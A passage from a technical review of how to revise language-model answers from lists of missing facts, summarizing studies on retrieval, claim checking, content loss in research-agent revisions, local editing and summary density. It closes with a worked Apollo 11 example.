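2. Extract useful information from the passages, with a citation for each piece. A second model discards anything the cited passage does not support.
3. Ask the model whether it can now answer. If not, it returns "unanswerable" and describes what is missing.
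4. Turn that description into up to three simpler queries, search again and filter out irrelevant sentences.
5. Repeat until the model can answer or reaches the limit on rounds.

For example, to find the birthplace of a film's director, the model first has to find out who the director was. After the first search, the director's name is still missing, so the model searches for it next.

GPT-3.5 usually recognized such gaps, correctly returning "unanswerable" 95.6 percent of the time on average when Wang and colleagues withheld part of the evidence. The support check in the second step raised the precision of extracted information from 89.3 to 94.8 percent on one dataset and from 91.8 to 94.6 percent on another. Across six sets of questions, MIGRES's accuracy was 1.5 to 7.5 percentage points higher than that of the best simpler retrieval method. It used 6.4 to 9.5 model calls on questions that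 needed several steps and about 3.5 to 4 on the others.

If no relevant passage survives the filter, MIGRES prompts the model to supply the information from memory, which is risky for missing-fact lists. With GPT-3.5, the recalled text contained the needed answer 45.5 percent of the time on one multi-step dataset and 54.6 percent on another. With GPT-4, the figures were 87.7 and 77.5 percent. This fallback slightly improved most accuracy scores, because a right guess raises the score and a wrong one is scored no worse than a missing answer. In a revision, the same step would put unsupported facts into the answer, so "not found" is a better result.

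Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) test a similar method in *Retrieval Feedback Memory Enhancement Large Model Retrieval Generation Method*. It writes each missing fact as a relation with a blank, such as a film, the word "director" and an empty space for the name. It keeps searching until a small trained classifier labels the evidence sufficient, and only then writes the answer. With Mistral-7B, average accuracy was 50.7 percent, compared with 44.8 percent for the best alternative. With Gemma-2B, however, it was 44.7 percent, below the best alternative's 46.8 percent. Both studies scored short answers, so neither shows how retrieval during a rewrite affects the rest of a long answer.

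Plan-and-refine does use long answers. In this method, by Salemi, Samarinas and Zamani (2026), in *Plan-and-Refine in RAG*, a model first lists up to five aspects that a full answer should cover, with a reason and a search query for each. It writes an answer from the retrieved documents, and an editor repeatedly revises it using the same plan. The full system does this for four plans, and a trained scorer picks the best version. Its factuality score measures support in a document collection, which is groundedness in the sense used here. These are the results for Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on 200 open-ended questions:

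| Method | Coverage | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 60.6 | 49.4 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 54.6 | 59.0 |
| One plan, no editing | 65.4 | 58.1 |
| One plan, repeated editing | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Four plans, repeated editing | 63.2 | 62.4 |

Ordinary retrieval improved groundedness by almost 10 points but reduced coverage by 6, probably because the documents it found were similar to one another. Searching for each aspect separately recovered the lost coverage. Editing and selection then improved groundedness further but slightly reduced coverage. The scorer chose among the edited versions, so this gain does not come from editing alone.

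On a second set of 179 queries, Salemi and colleagues tested a single plan without trained planning or editing. Coverage rose from 50.8 to 66.7, but groundedness fell from 67.2 to 63.3. Asking for more aspects can therefore bring in unsupported claims, even with a search for each aspect. The full system balanced coverage and groundedness better, but it needed 16 generated or edited answers per question. In a small comparison with the best retrieval baseline on 50 questions, two annotators found the full system more accurate for 35 percent, less accurate for 9 percent, and no different for the rest.

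### Letting the model answer "not found"

A search can fail, so the model must be allowed to leave a gap. It should probably report "not found" in a separate note to the checker, which can then remove the entry from the next list. Otherwise the model will be asked repeatedly for a fact it can't find, and each time it may guess. The answer itself should mention the gap only if the reader needs to know about it, and an answer written in character should do so in that character's voice.

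Allowing a model to abstain does not by itself stop it from inventing details. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) cites several studies in which models that could abstain still made confident false claims and also refused legitimate questions. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, rewarding only groundedness nearly doubled the share of answers with no unsupported sentence, but coverage fell by more than a quarter because the model had learned to leave things out.

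This safeguard needs no extra calls, but it reduces coverage whenever the model returns "not found" for a fact it could have found. A study should therefore report how many entries ended as "not found" and check a sample of them to see whether the facts were available.

### Checking new claims after the rewrite

The last safeguard is to extract the revision's claims, pick out those that were not in the draft, and check each one. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced an early form of this, in which the model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its facts, answers them separately and then revises. In the factored version, the model cannot see the draft while answering the questions, so it is less likely to repeat the draft's mistakes, but it still relies on the same memory. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language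 Models* (2026) points out that the value of a second pass depends on what information it uses that the first did not have.

A checker with a reliable source knows more, but it also makes mistakes. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured them in unusual detail in November 2026. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim about the guidelines with five retrieved excerpts, and the system rewrote the claims it judged false. The researchers ran this three times with each of four retrieval setups, then reviewed all 606 claims that the first check had flagged:

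| What the review found | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| The claim was false | 284 |
| The checker was wrong | 235 |
| The claim differed between sources | 50 |
| The claim matched a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Fewer than half of the flags were real errors. A system that rewrites every flagged claim would therefore often change something correct.

Overall, Masimov and colleagues estimate that checking reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold, but correction itself introduced 35 percent of the errors that remained. A cardiology guideline is also easier to check against than the open web, because its recommendations and thresholds are precise.

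One run of the checker caught only 36 to 41 percent of the false claims that the researchers eventually identified, while three runs together caught 71 to 80 percent. Three runs cost three times as much, and their combined flags include the false alarms from every run. The whole project, with 1,920 runs, cost $51.82, or under three cents a run. Checking only the new claims in a revision would cost even less, and it would keep the checker from changing facts that were already right in the draft.

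When a new claim is flagged, the safest response is to check the source again before changing anything. If the source contradicts the claim, the system can correct it. If the source doesn't address the claim, removing it loses at most one fact of coverage, while rewriting it again could introduce a new error. Any corrected claim needs its own check.

### When the checker's own item is false

All of these safeguards can fail if an item on the list is false. Suppose one item is that Apollo 11 splashed down in the Atlantic. The reviser adds it, and the checker marks it as covered. If the checker verifies claims against the same faulty reference, it counts the sentence as true. Measured coverage rises from six facts to seven and measured precision stays at 100 percent, although the revision contains an error that the draft did not.

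The main protection is to filter the list before use, as described earlier, and to check the source as well as the fact. A prompt in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) has a model open each cited web page, confirm that the page concerns the right subject, and check that the quoted words appear there exactly. This catches invented sources and misquotations but not a real page that is wrong or out of date.

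The check after the rewrite should therefore use a different source from the one behind the list, and preferably a different model. Two models can still disagree often: when Masimov and colleagues had a second model judge 906 of the first checker's decisions, the two agreed on 74.2 percent, with a kappa of 0.505. Items the models disagree on are worth sending to a person. The reviser should also be free to dispute an entry and leave it out, because a missing splashdown location does less harm than a wrong one.

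## Preserving what the first answer got right

A revision can cover less than the draft even when every addition is true, because the model also rewrites the text around the new facts. The clearest measurements of this loss come from research agents, whose reports run to thousands of words and so contain a lot of correct content that a revision can drop.

### How much research agents lose

In January 2026, Chen and colleagues published Mr Dre, an evaluation of whether such agents can revise a report without damaging it. They used 266 questions from three datasets, averaging 13 to 26 expected facts per question, depending on the dataset. Five agents wrote a report on each question and then revised it in response to one of three kinds of message: a comment on a single missing point, phrased as a user might put it; a request for a change of format, such as adding a glossary; or an instruction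 only to reflect on the report and revise it.

The table gives the break rate (the share of covered facts that the revision dropped or weakened) for each message. The last two columns are for the message that names a missing point. The coverage change is a simple average over the three datasets.

| Agent | Break rate, missing point | Break rate, format | Break rate, reflection | Average break rate | Missing point added | Coverage change |
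|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% | 19.8% | 93.6% | −5.9 points |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% | 27.5% | 92.6% | −10.1 points |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 93.0% | −8.5 points |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% | 21.5% | 90.2% | −5.0 points |
| DR Tulu | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% | 16.3% | 90.3% | +0.3 points |

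The agents nearly always added the missing point, but they broke an average of about 31 percent of the facts they had already covered. Coverage fell for every agent except DR Tulu, whose coverage barely changed.

The paper's headline result is that agents break 16 to 28 percent of covered content, based on each agent's average break rate over the three kinds of message (fifth column). For missing-fact lists, the first column is more relevant, and its range is 24 to 39 percent.

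By a rough count, one added fact could not make up for the losses. On the dataset with about 26 expected facts per question, the first reports by OpenAI's agent covered about 62 percent of them, or 16 facts. At a break rate of 30 percent, the revisions broke nearly five of those, while the agent was asked to add only one new fact. Coverage fell by only 6.6 points, or fewer than two facts, so many of the breaks must have been partial, or the revisions must have added some facts that nobody had asked for.

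Requests to change only the format also reduced coverage, by between 1.0 and 16.2 points, for every agent on every dataset. In one case, the user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir. The agent shortened the sentences and left out a paragraph of the company's history.

Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's larger o3-deep-research on ten of the questions. When the message named a missing point, the model's revisions broke 19.1 percent of the facts that its first answers had covered. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate.

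### Facts that lose their sources

A revision can keep a fact but drop the citation that supported it. Coverage does not measure this loss, so Chen and colleagues also scored citation faithfulness, the share of cited claims supported by their sources. When the message named a missing point, the score fell on every dataset for all four agents that cite sources. DR Tulu lost 4 to 6 points, OpenAI's agent 10 to 17, and Sonar 9 to 27.

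The reasons varied by agent. The first reports by OpenAI's agent averaged 20.6 supported claims and 15.2 citations, while its revisions averaged 11.4 and 8.6. When asked to reflect, LangChain's agent added about 11 claims per report, but fewer than two of them were supported. After the same request, 68 percent of Sonar's reports had no citations.

In another example, a user asked for more detail on the creative abilities of DeepSeek's R1 model. The first report cited 34 numbered sources throughout the text. The revision listed 20 sources and had no citation markers in the passage shown, so a reader could no longer tell which source supported which claim.

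### Further rounds and longer lists

Chen and colleagues also ran three revisions in a row on 75 of the questions, naming one new missing point in each message. They compared the results with an ideal agent that adds every point without damaging the rest of the answer. After the third revision, OpenAI's agent scored 9 points below this ideal and Sonar scored 26 below.

Agents also dropped facts that earlier feedback had told them to add. After the first revision, Sonar's report contained 90 percent of the points users had requested. After the third, it contained only 66 percent of all the points requested so far, although the earlier messages were still in Sonar's input. The break rates of OpenAI's agent, LangChain's agent and DR Tulu fell from an average of 33 percent in the first revision to 21 percent in the third, but those of Sonar and Tongyi stayed high.

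Naming several missing points at once worked better. Agents still added most of them, coverage rose more, and the break rate fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents edit less disruptively when they have more to fix. But part of the drop in the break rate may come from how the researchers chose the points. The list could include points that the report already partly covered, and these also count toward the break rate. A longer list names more of them, and an agent is unlikely to weaken a point it has just been asked to strengthen.

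A request about one point may also shift the focus of the whole report to that point. In the DeepSeek example, the first section of the original report was about an earlier model, V3, but after the request about R1, the first section was about R1. One example cannot establish the cause, but such a shift would explain why a narrow request did more damage than a vague request to reflect.

It is better to send the model all the verified missing facts at once, because sending them one at a time requires more rewrites, and each rewrite could damage any part of the answer.

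### Feedback on how to do the research

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested broader feedback, which told the agent how to improve its research. A model worked out what had gone wrong in the research from the criteria a report had met and failed, then wrote advice on two or three themes. For example, it might advise using quarterly company filings instead of annual summaries. The advice could not reveal the missing facts, so the agent had to find them.

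The researchers used LangChain's agent with three models on 50 research tasks, which had 1,998 criteria in total. Most criteria were expected facts or points of analysis, and the rest were about presentation and citations. GPT-5.2 judged whether each criterion was met. The table gives weighted scores out of 100.

| Model | First report | After one round | After two rounds | Criteria lost in round one | Criteria lost in round two |
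|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 14.5% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 56.2 | 51.2 | 16.9% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 65.4 | 69.4 | 13.4% | 9.0% |

The first round of revision raised scores by 8 to 15 points, while the second changed them by +1.3, −5.0 and +4.0 points. In the first round of a task about detecting deepfakes, the advice was to look at specific detection systems and primary legal texts, and the score rose from 50 to 79. But the revision dropped a statistic about gender that had been in the first report.

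On a task about the finances of the exchange operator CME Group, the score fell from 14.0 to 10.1. The advice was good and the agent followed some of it, but it could not find a cash-flow figure that several calculations depended on. In the rewrite, it also replaced a correct income figure with a wrong one and left a $500 million debt out of the list.

The counts for GPT-4.1 show why the second round was harder:

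| | Met before | Failed before | Gained | Lost | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 984 | 1,014 | 374 | 166 | 1,192 |
| Round two | 1,192 | 806 | 219 | 281 | 1,130 |

By the second round, the model had fewer criteria left to gain and more to lose. For a net gain, it had to lose fewer than 374 of 984 criteria (38 percent) in the first round and fewer than 219 of 1,192 (18 percent) in the second. At the first round's loss rate, the second round would still have produced a slight net gain, but the rate rose to 23.6 percent.

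Sabharwal and colleagues also found that a second round helped weak reports more than strong ones. The GPT-4.1 reports that improved in the second round had averaged 44.7 beforehand, compared with 66.2 for those that got worse. They attribute this to the weaker reports having more room to improve. Chance could produce some of the same pattern, because a report that scored unusually well by luck will tend to score lower next time.

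### Why a rewrite loses content

In each round, LangChain's agent plans the research again, searches the web, and writes a new report from what it finds. The old report is part of its input, but no step copies the old sentences into the new report, so a fact can be lost in the planning, the search or the writing.

To see how much text survived the second round, Sabharwal and colleagues measured how many of the old citations and five-word sequences appeared in the new report:

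| Model | Citations kept | Five-word sequences kept | Criteria lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.0% | 1.8% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.2% | 6.6% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54.0% | 26.7% | 9.0% |

The models that reused more of the old report lost fewer criteria. This supports the idea that rewriting causes the losses, but three models are not much evidence, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differed in other ways. Its reports grew from about 9,300 to 10,200 words in the second round, while GPT-4.1's stayed at about 2,500. An agent that adds facts without lengthening the report must cut or compress something else. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran more than four times as many searches as GPT-4.1 in the second round and read about four times as much text.

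Rewording does not necessarily lose facts either. GPT-4.1 kept hardly any five-word sequences from the old reports, yet its new reports still met 76 percent of the criteria that the old ones had met.

*How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) reports a more direct experiment, using models that can fill in a gap in the middle of a file. Widening the gap to include more code that was already correct forced the models to regenerate that code too, and the resulting program could fail even though the gap covered everything that needed changing. The same may be true of prose, though there a model can reword a fact without breaking anything.

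Telling the agent to keep everything in the old report that is still valid isn't enough to prevent losses. Sabharwal and colleagues' prompt included this instruction, and their agents still lost some of the criteria they had met. The feedback does not seem to be the main cause of these losses. When the agents received only a request to reflect, they lost 12.9 to 16.0 percent of the criteria they had met, about the same as in the first round of real feedback.

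Chen and colleagues found a much larger difference for the same LangChain agent, which they ran mainly on GPT-4.1-mini. The break rate was 8.5 percent after a request to reflect and 38.6 percent after a message about one missing point. Their messages were narrower, which fits the idea that a narrow request makes the report focus on one topic. They also counted partial losses, while Sabharwal and colleagues counted only criteria that went from met to not met.

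Neither study shows how much of the loss is ordinary variation. An agent that writes two reports on the same question from scratch will cover different facts each time. If the second report omits 15 percent of what the first covered, a revision with the same loss is no better at preserving content than starting over. Comparing revisions with independent second reports would settle this. Chen and colleagues write that the causes of the losses are not yet fully understood.

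### Why the RefineBench results look so different

In RefineBench, Lee and colleagues had models revise their answers from lists of missing items, and the best models finished with more than 98 percent coverage. GPT-4.1 finished with 97.8 percent there but lost 17 to 24 percent of its criteria per round as a research agent, so the choice of models cannot explain the difference.

The RefineBench checker lists every failed item in every round, so if a revision drops an item, that item goes back on the list and the model can restore it. In Mr Dre, a dropped fact returns only if the next message happens to name it.

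This helps in later rounds but cannot explain the first round. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had break rates of at most about 5 and 7 percent in their first revisions, before any lost item could have returned to the list, so they must have damaged their answers less to begin with.

Length probably explains some of this. RefineBench answers respond to exam-style problems with about ten checklist items, while the reports in Mr Dre averaged about 4,500 tokens, or 9,500 for Sonar. The model can also revise an exam answer without searching the web again, so it is less likely to replace its original material. A complete list also gives the model all the gaps at once, and in Mr Dre, too, complete lists went with lower break rates.

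The scoring also differs. RefineBench marks each item as met or not met, so a fact that becomes vaguer may still pass, whereas Mr Dre would count the same change as a break. This can explain only part of the gap, since Sabharwal and colleagues also used met-or-not-met scoring and still found large losses.

No study has varied these conditions one at a time. Until one does, the RefineBench results are the better guide to revising a short answer from a complete list, and the agent results are better for a long report that the system researches again.

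### Edit plans and separate revisers

Chen and colleagues tested two remedies with OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's message into an edit plan before the agent saw it. Each step was a deletion, insertion or modification, listed with its section and a short quotation marking the exact place. The plan described what to add but could not supply facts. A fixed instruction then told the agent to make only those edits and not to rewrite whole sections.

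In the second remedy, the researchers had another model revise the report. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model that follows instructions well, and allowed it up to ten web searches. They prompted it to address the feedback without changing other parts of the report. The table shows the results on 75 questions when the feedback listed one missing point.

| Agent and method | Break rate | Coverage change | Citation faithfulness change | Groundedness change |
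|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no remedy | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 | −13.9 |
| OpenAI, edit plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 | −13.8 |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 | −9.4 |
| DR Tulu, no remedy | 25.6% | +0.6 | −4.1 | −4.0 |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| DR Tulu, separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 | −8.4 | −11.3 |

Both remedies worked well for coverage. The edit plan cut the break rate of OpenAI's agent by almost half, and the reviser cut it by almost two-thirds. A small model that made limited changes preserved the report better than the agent that wrote it.

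Citation faithfulness, however, fell even further with either remedy for OpenAI's agent, and with the reviser for DR Tulu. Only DR Tulu with an edit plan avoided a loss. A reviser therefore needs separate instructions to keep each citation with its claim, and someone has to check that it did.

The remedies helped less with format requests. The edit plan lowered the break rate of OpenAI's agent from 19.1 to 14.5 percent, but neither remedy made much difference for DR Tulu. A format change is hard to confine to a few places because it often affects the whole report.

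With both remedies, the model was told to make local edits but still had to output the complete report. Nothing stopped it from changing other sentences as it copied them.

### Local edits compared with full rewrites

A program can enforce the limit by having the model return only its changes. Shi and Li (2026), in *MemMend*, tested this in November 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions about long records of past conversations. Their method works as follows:

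1. Simple rules pick out answers that may be incomplete: those that say the information is unavailable, those to questions that ask for a list, and those longer than 20 words.
2. The model either keeps the answer or proposes one to three replacements. Each replacement quotes the words to change and cites the records that support the new wording.
3. A program checks that the quoted words occur exactly once in the answer, that the replacements don't overlap and that the cited records exist. For some kinds of correction, it also limits how many new words the model can add.
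4. If a proposal fails, the model gets one more try. If that also fails, the old answer stays.

The program can change only the quoted words. It does not check whether the cited record supports the change, so the new text can still be wrong.

In the most direct comparison, the model revised the same 886 answers, selected from 1,986, once with local edits and once with full rewrites. Local edits scored 0.8 points higher on F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer. A judge model scored the rewrites 0.3 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate check of 250 questions, neither method turned an adequate answer into an inadequate one.

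So on short answers, local editing had only a small advantage over careful rewriting. A second test, on 451 questions about records of past computer tasks, showed a much bigger effect from unrestricted revision:

| Method | Answers revised or reviewed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | – | 183 |
| Local edits to selected answers | 57 | 186 |
| Rewrites of selected answers | 57 | 184 |
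| Local edits, every answer reviewed | 451 | 185 |
| General revision of every answer | 451 | 152 |

General revision repaired three answers and damaged 34. Local editing avoided this damage even when the model reviewed every answer, but the local editor could also leave an answer unchanged, which may account for much of the benefit. Rewriting only the selected answers was about as safe as editing them locally, so leaving good answers alone seems to have mattered at least as much as the form of the edit.

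Local editing can also add too little. On 200 questions about fictional characters' conversations, Shi and Li scored MemMend's answers at 22.0 for completeness, compared with 30.5 for three rounds of free revision. This is a serious drawback when the goal is to add missing facts. A system that works from a list should allow as many edits as there are entries.

Models trained to edit also have a mixed record against models trained to rewrite. *Reviser* (2026) compared small models of both kinds, at 100 and 300 million parameters. The editing models did better overall on one set of editing tasks, mainly because when the rewriting models removed bias from a passage, they also changed text they should have kept. The rewriting models were better at correcting grammar.

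*Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) tested ways to update summaries of developing news after later reports had made them out of date. Local repairs worked best for updated numbers and other specific facts. Writing a new summary gave better results overall, because many stories had changed too much for a few replacements to fix. A missing-fact list usually doesn't change the draft's main account, so local edits should suit most entries, but an entry that overturns the draft's conclusion calls for a rewrite.

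Local edits can also end up in the wrong place. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested the common method of searching for a phrase and replacing it. Even with the correct edit supplied, 11 of 97 replacements went wrong, all because the phrase appeared more than once and the program changed the first match. Requiring a unique phrase, as MemMend does, prevents this.

### Long chains of edits

A user may ask for many changes to the same text over days or weeks. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models in April 2026 on chains of 20 edits. The documents came from 52 fields and included recipes, accounts, computer code and sheet music.

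The edits came in pairs, with the second reversing the first. For example, a model might split a list of expenses into separate files by category and then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would end with the original document, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing reference answers. A program for each type of document compared the result with the original and ignored harmless differences, such as 0.2 kilograms of butter instead of 200 grams.

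After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 80.9 percent of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1 percent and GPT-5.4 71.5 percent. The average for all 19 models was about 50 percent. The tasks reorganized whole documents instead of adding a few facts, so these figures don't measure how often adding facts breaks correct content. Edits that restructured a document did more damage than local ones, so adding facts should be safer.

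About 80 percent of the total damage came from large single losses. A model might complete several pairs of edits almost perfectly and then lose 10 to 30 points in one pair. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the leading ones more often kept it but introduced errors, which a check for missing passages would not catch.

Longer documents degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4 percent of documents with about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9 percent of those with 10,000. When Laban and colleagues extended the chains to 100 edits, its score on the standard documents fell below 60 percent and was still declining.

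All four GPT models did slightly worse when the researchers gave them tools for reading files, writing files and running code. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3 percent. The models often used the tools to rewrite whole files, so the experiment did not test what happens when models are restricted to local edits. *DocOps* (2026) similarly found that agents did worse on document tasks that required them to keep track of more steps and preserve more of the document's structure.

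A short trial can be misleading. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91 percent after two edits, but only 48 and 64 percent, respectively, after 20. For a text that will go through many revisions, the safest approach is to keep the original and compare every version with it. If each version is compared only with the previous one, slow changes can be missed and an old error can be mistaken for correct text.

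### A procedure for keeping correct content

The following steps combine the methods above. The evidence supports several of them individually, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

**1. Recording what the draft covers.** The checker compares the draft with the expected facts to make the missing-fact list, so it can also save the facts it finds. Each entry should include the sentence that states the fact and any citation. For the Apollo 11 draft, the record has six facts, including "on a Saturn V rocket". The record should also include correct details that were not among the expected facts, because the checker would not otherwise detect if the revision dropped them.

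**2. Edit locally.** Ask the model for insertions and replacements instead of a new answer, and have a program apply them. Each edit should quote words that appear only once in the draft. "On the Moon" appears twice in the Apollo draft, but "landed on the Moon" appears once. Three edits are enough to add all four missing facts:

- Replace "landed on the Moon" with "landed in the Moon's Sea of Tranquility".
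- After "followed him onto the surface", insert "while Michael Collins stayed in lunar orbit".
- Add a final sentence about the splashdown and the lunar samples.

The result is:

> Apollo 11 lifted off on 16 July 1969 on a Saturn V rocket. Its lunar module, the Eagle, landed in the Moon's Sea of Tranquility on 20 July 1969. Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon, and Buzz Aldrin followed him onto the surface while Michael Collins stayed in lunar orbit. The crew splashed down in the Pacific Ocean on 24 July 1969 with about 21.5 kilograms of lunar rock and soil.

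This version has all ten expected facts, and the rocket is still there because no edit touched the first sentence.

**3. Comparing the two versions.** A program can confirm that the text outside the edits is identical. Inside the edits, and everywhere after a full rewrite, the checker should look for each recorded fact and its citation. If it marks a fact as lost, the check should be repeated before anyone acts on the result, because judge models sometimes miss facts that are present.

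Simple automatic checks help but can miss lost content. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes a system for scientific papers that accepts an edit only if the document still builds and every citation and number appears in an approved record. Otherwise it returns to the last good version. In a test with the model qwen3.7-plus, all 144 accepted edits passed both checks, but about eight of them failed to preserve an unrelated sentence. Deleting a sentence adds no false number or invented citation, so the checks had no reason to reject the edit.

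When a revision drops a correct fact, restoring the original wording where possible avoids the new losses that another rewrite could cause. If a rewritten Apollo answer says only that the mission "lifted off on 16 July 1969", a program can reinsert "on a Saturn V rocket" from the record of the first answer. If the old wording no longer fits, the model can make a local edit that adds the fact. If the revision has lost more than it gained and repairs do not help, the first answer is the better one to keep.

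A revision should not restore a fact that the checker has since found to be false, because the record should protect only the draft's correct content.

**5. Checking for contradictions.** A correct local edit can still conflict with a sentence elsewhere in the answer. *HiCaM* (2025), which addresses changes to long texts, describes this as a failure to update passages logically connected to the edit. If the Apollo draft had also said that all three astronauts walked on the Moon, adding that Collins stayed in orbit would have made the answer contradict itself. Comparing recorded facts would not reveal the contradiction if the false sentence was never in the record.

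The checker should therefore read the whole finished answer and compare each new fact with every passage about the same person, date, number or event. If two passages conflict, it should check the source to see which is right and correct the wrong version everywhere it appears. These corrections are also edits, so the comparison in step 3 has to include them.

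## Deciding how much to add and when to stop

A revision that keeps every correct fact and adds nothing false can still be worse than the draft. The new material may have little to do with the question, or it may make the answer so dense that it is hard to follow. Coverage and precision don't measure this over-correction by addition, because adding a true but irrelevant sentence lowers neither score.

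### Chain of Density

In *From Sparse to Dense*, Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how much added detail is too much. They had GPT-4 summarize 100 news articles with a prompt they called Chain of Density. GPT-4 first wrote a deliberately vague summary of about 80 words. It then named one to three entities, such as people, places or amounts, from the article that the summary lacked, and rewrote the summary at the same length to include them. It repeated this until it had five versions.

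The prompt required each new entity to be relevant to the main story and present in the article. It also included the instruction "Never drop entities from the previous summary." If GPT-4 could not make enough room by tightening the text, it had to add fewer entities.

The table shows GPT-4's ratings out of 5 and the votes of four of the paper's authors, who each chose the best version of every summary.

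| Version | Entities | Informativeness | Coherence | First-place votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 4.34 | 4.96 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 8.7 | 4.62 | 4.92 | 30.8% |
| 3 | 9.9 | 4.67 | 4.84 | 23.0% |
| 4 | 10.8 | 4.74 | 4.75 | 22.5% |
| 5 | 12.1 | 4.73 | 4.61 | 15.5% |

The number of entities in the summaries almost doubled across the versions. Informativeness stopped rising after the fourth version, while coherence fell by slightly more each time. Version 2 won the most votes overall and came first or tied for first with three of the four raters. (The paper's text lists version 1 as the winner, but version 2 leads in its vote counts.) Versions 3 to 5 together still took 61 percent of the votes, and Adams and colleagues concluded that people prefer summaries about as dense as version 3, which was as dense as summaries written by people.

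That conclusion is shaky. The raters' agreement was barely above chance (kappa = 0.112), and the low vote for version 1 is unsurprising because the prompt had asked for a vague summary. GPT-4's ordinary summaries of the same articles had 8.5 entities in about the same number of words, so a normal draft would start near version 2, where the votes peaked.

The relevance of the added details seems to have mattered as well as their number. In a story about Newcastle being refused a penalty, a rater preferred the version that added the opposing team and its goalscorers, because these details explained what a penalty could have changed. In a story about a cyberattack on the broadcaster TV5Monde, the preferred version left out the channel's worldwide audience and its partner organization. Making room for those details had also produced the awkward phrase "under a cyberattack confirmed by director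 Yves Bigot".

GPT-4 did not always follow the rule against dropping entities, even in the paper's example, a story about a crash at the Chinese Grand Prix. The third version no longer mentioned that the two drivers had been competing for 13th place, and the fourth no longer mentioned that Nico Rosberg drove a Mercedes. The total number of entities kept rising because GPT-4 added more than it dropped.

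Newer work also suggests that models tend to write densely. *Not too long do read* (2025) used seven readability formulas to compare very short summaries of scientific papers written by models and by researchers. The models' summaries scored as harder to read than the researchers' summaries and the original abstracts, possibly because they used more specialist terms. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), some readers complained that abstracts written by a model gave too much detail without separating the essential from the supplementary. Readers preferred human-written abstracts that a model had edited (45 percent, against 27 or 28 percent for the other kinds), but the preference was clear only among those who knew how each abstract had been written.

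### Describing gaps in general terms

A missing-fact list limits what the model adds, because each entry names one fact. *GIER* (Dewri, August 2025) tested looser guidance. The model received general descriptions of possible faults, such as leaving out context needed for a full answer. In each of five rounds, it scored its answer from 0 to 10 on each fault, explained the scores, planned a revision and rewrote the answer. The test used three tasks with 100 items each, so small differences mean little.

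In one task, the model had to select the sentences of a company's privacy policy that answered a user's question. Recall is the share of the correct sentences that it selected, and precision here is the share of selected sentences that were correct. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Round | Recall | Precision | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.07 |
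| 2 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.36 |

Drift measures how far the wrongly selected sentences were from the topic of the question. Dewri arranged privacy topics along a line and counted the steps between them, so a drift of 1 means the wrong sentences were on average one topic away. Most of the extra sentences were therefore related to the question, but a reader would still have had to sort through them.

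After revision, GPT-4.1 also answered 33 of the 50 questions that the policy did not answer, up from 21. One user asked whether anything not mentioned in the policy had been installed on their phone, which no policy could answer. The model answered it as a question about data collection.

Dewri then removed parts of the method to find out what caused the drift. Without the description of incomplete coverage, final precision was about 0.72 and recall about 0.34 (calculated from the reported percentage changes). Removing the warning against straying into other topics changed precision and recall by only two or three points, so the warning had little effect.

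Removing the scoring and explanation step gave a more useful result. Precision stayed at about 0.70 and recall reached about 0.55, both higher than in the first answer. Asking the model to explain each fault at length seems to have encouraged it to find faults.

The second task was to decide whether a scientific abstract supported a claim and to give the evidence. GPT-4.1's recall of the evidence rose from 0.74 to 0.85 without a similar drawback, and the share of its explanation quoted from the abstract rose from 0.58 to 0.63. For the other three models, recall rose by 5 to 7 points but the quoted share fell: from 0.48 to 0.36 for GPT-4o mini, from 0.43 to 0.41 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.38 for Llama 3.3 70B. A larger share of their explanations was therefore in their own words, though not necessarily less grounded, since a model can paraphrase a source accurately.

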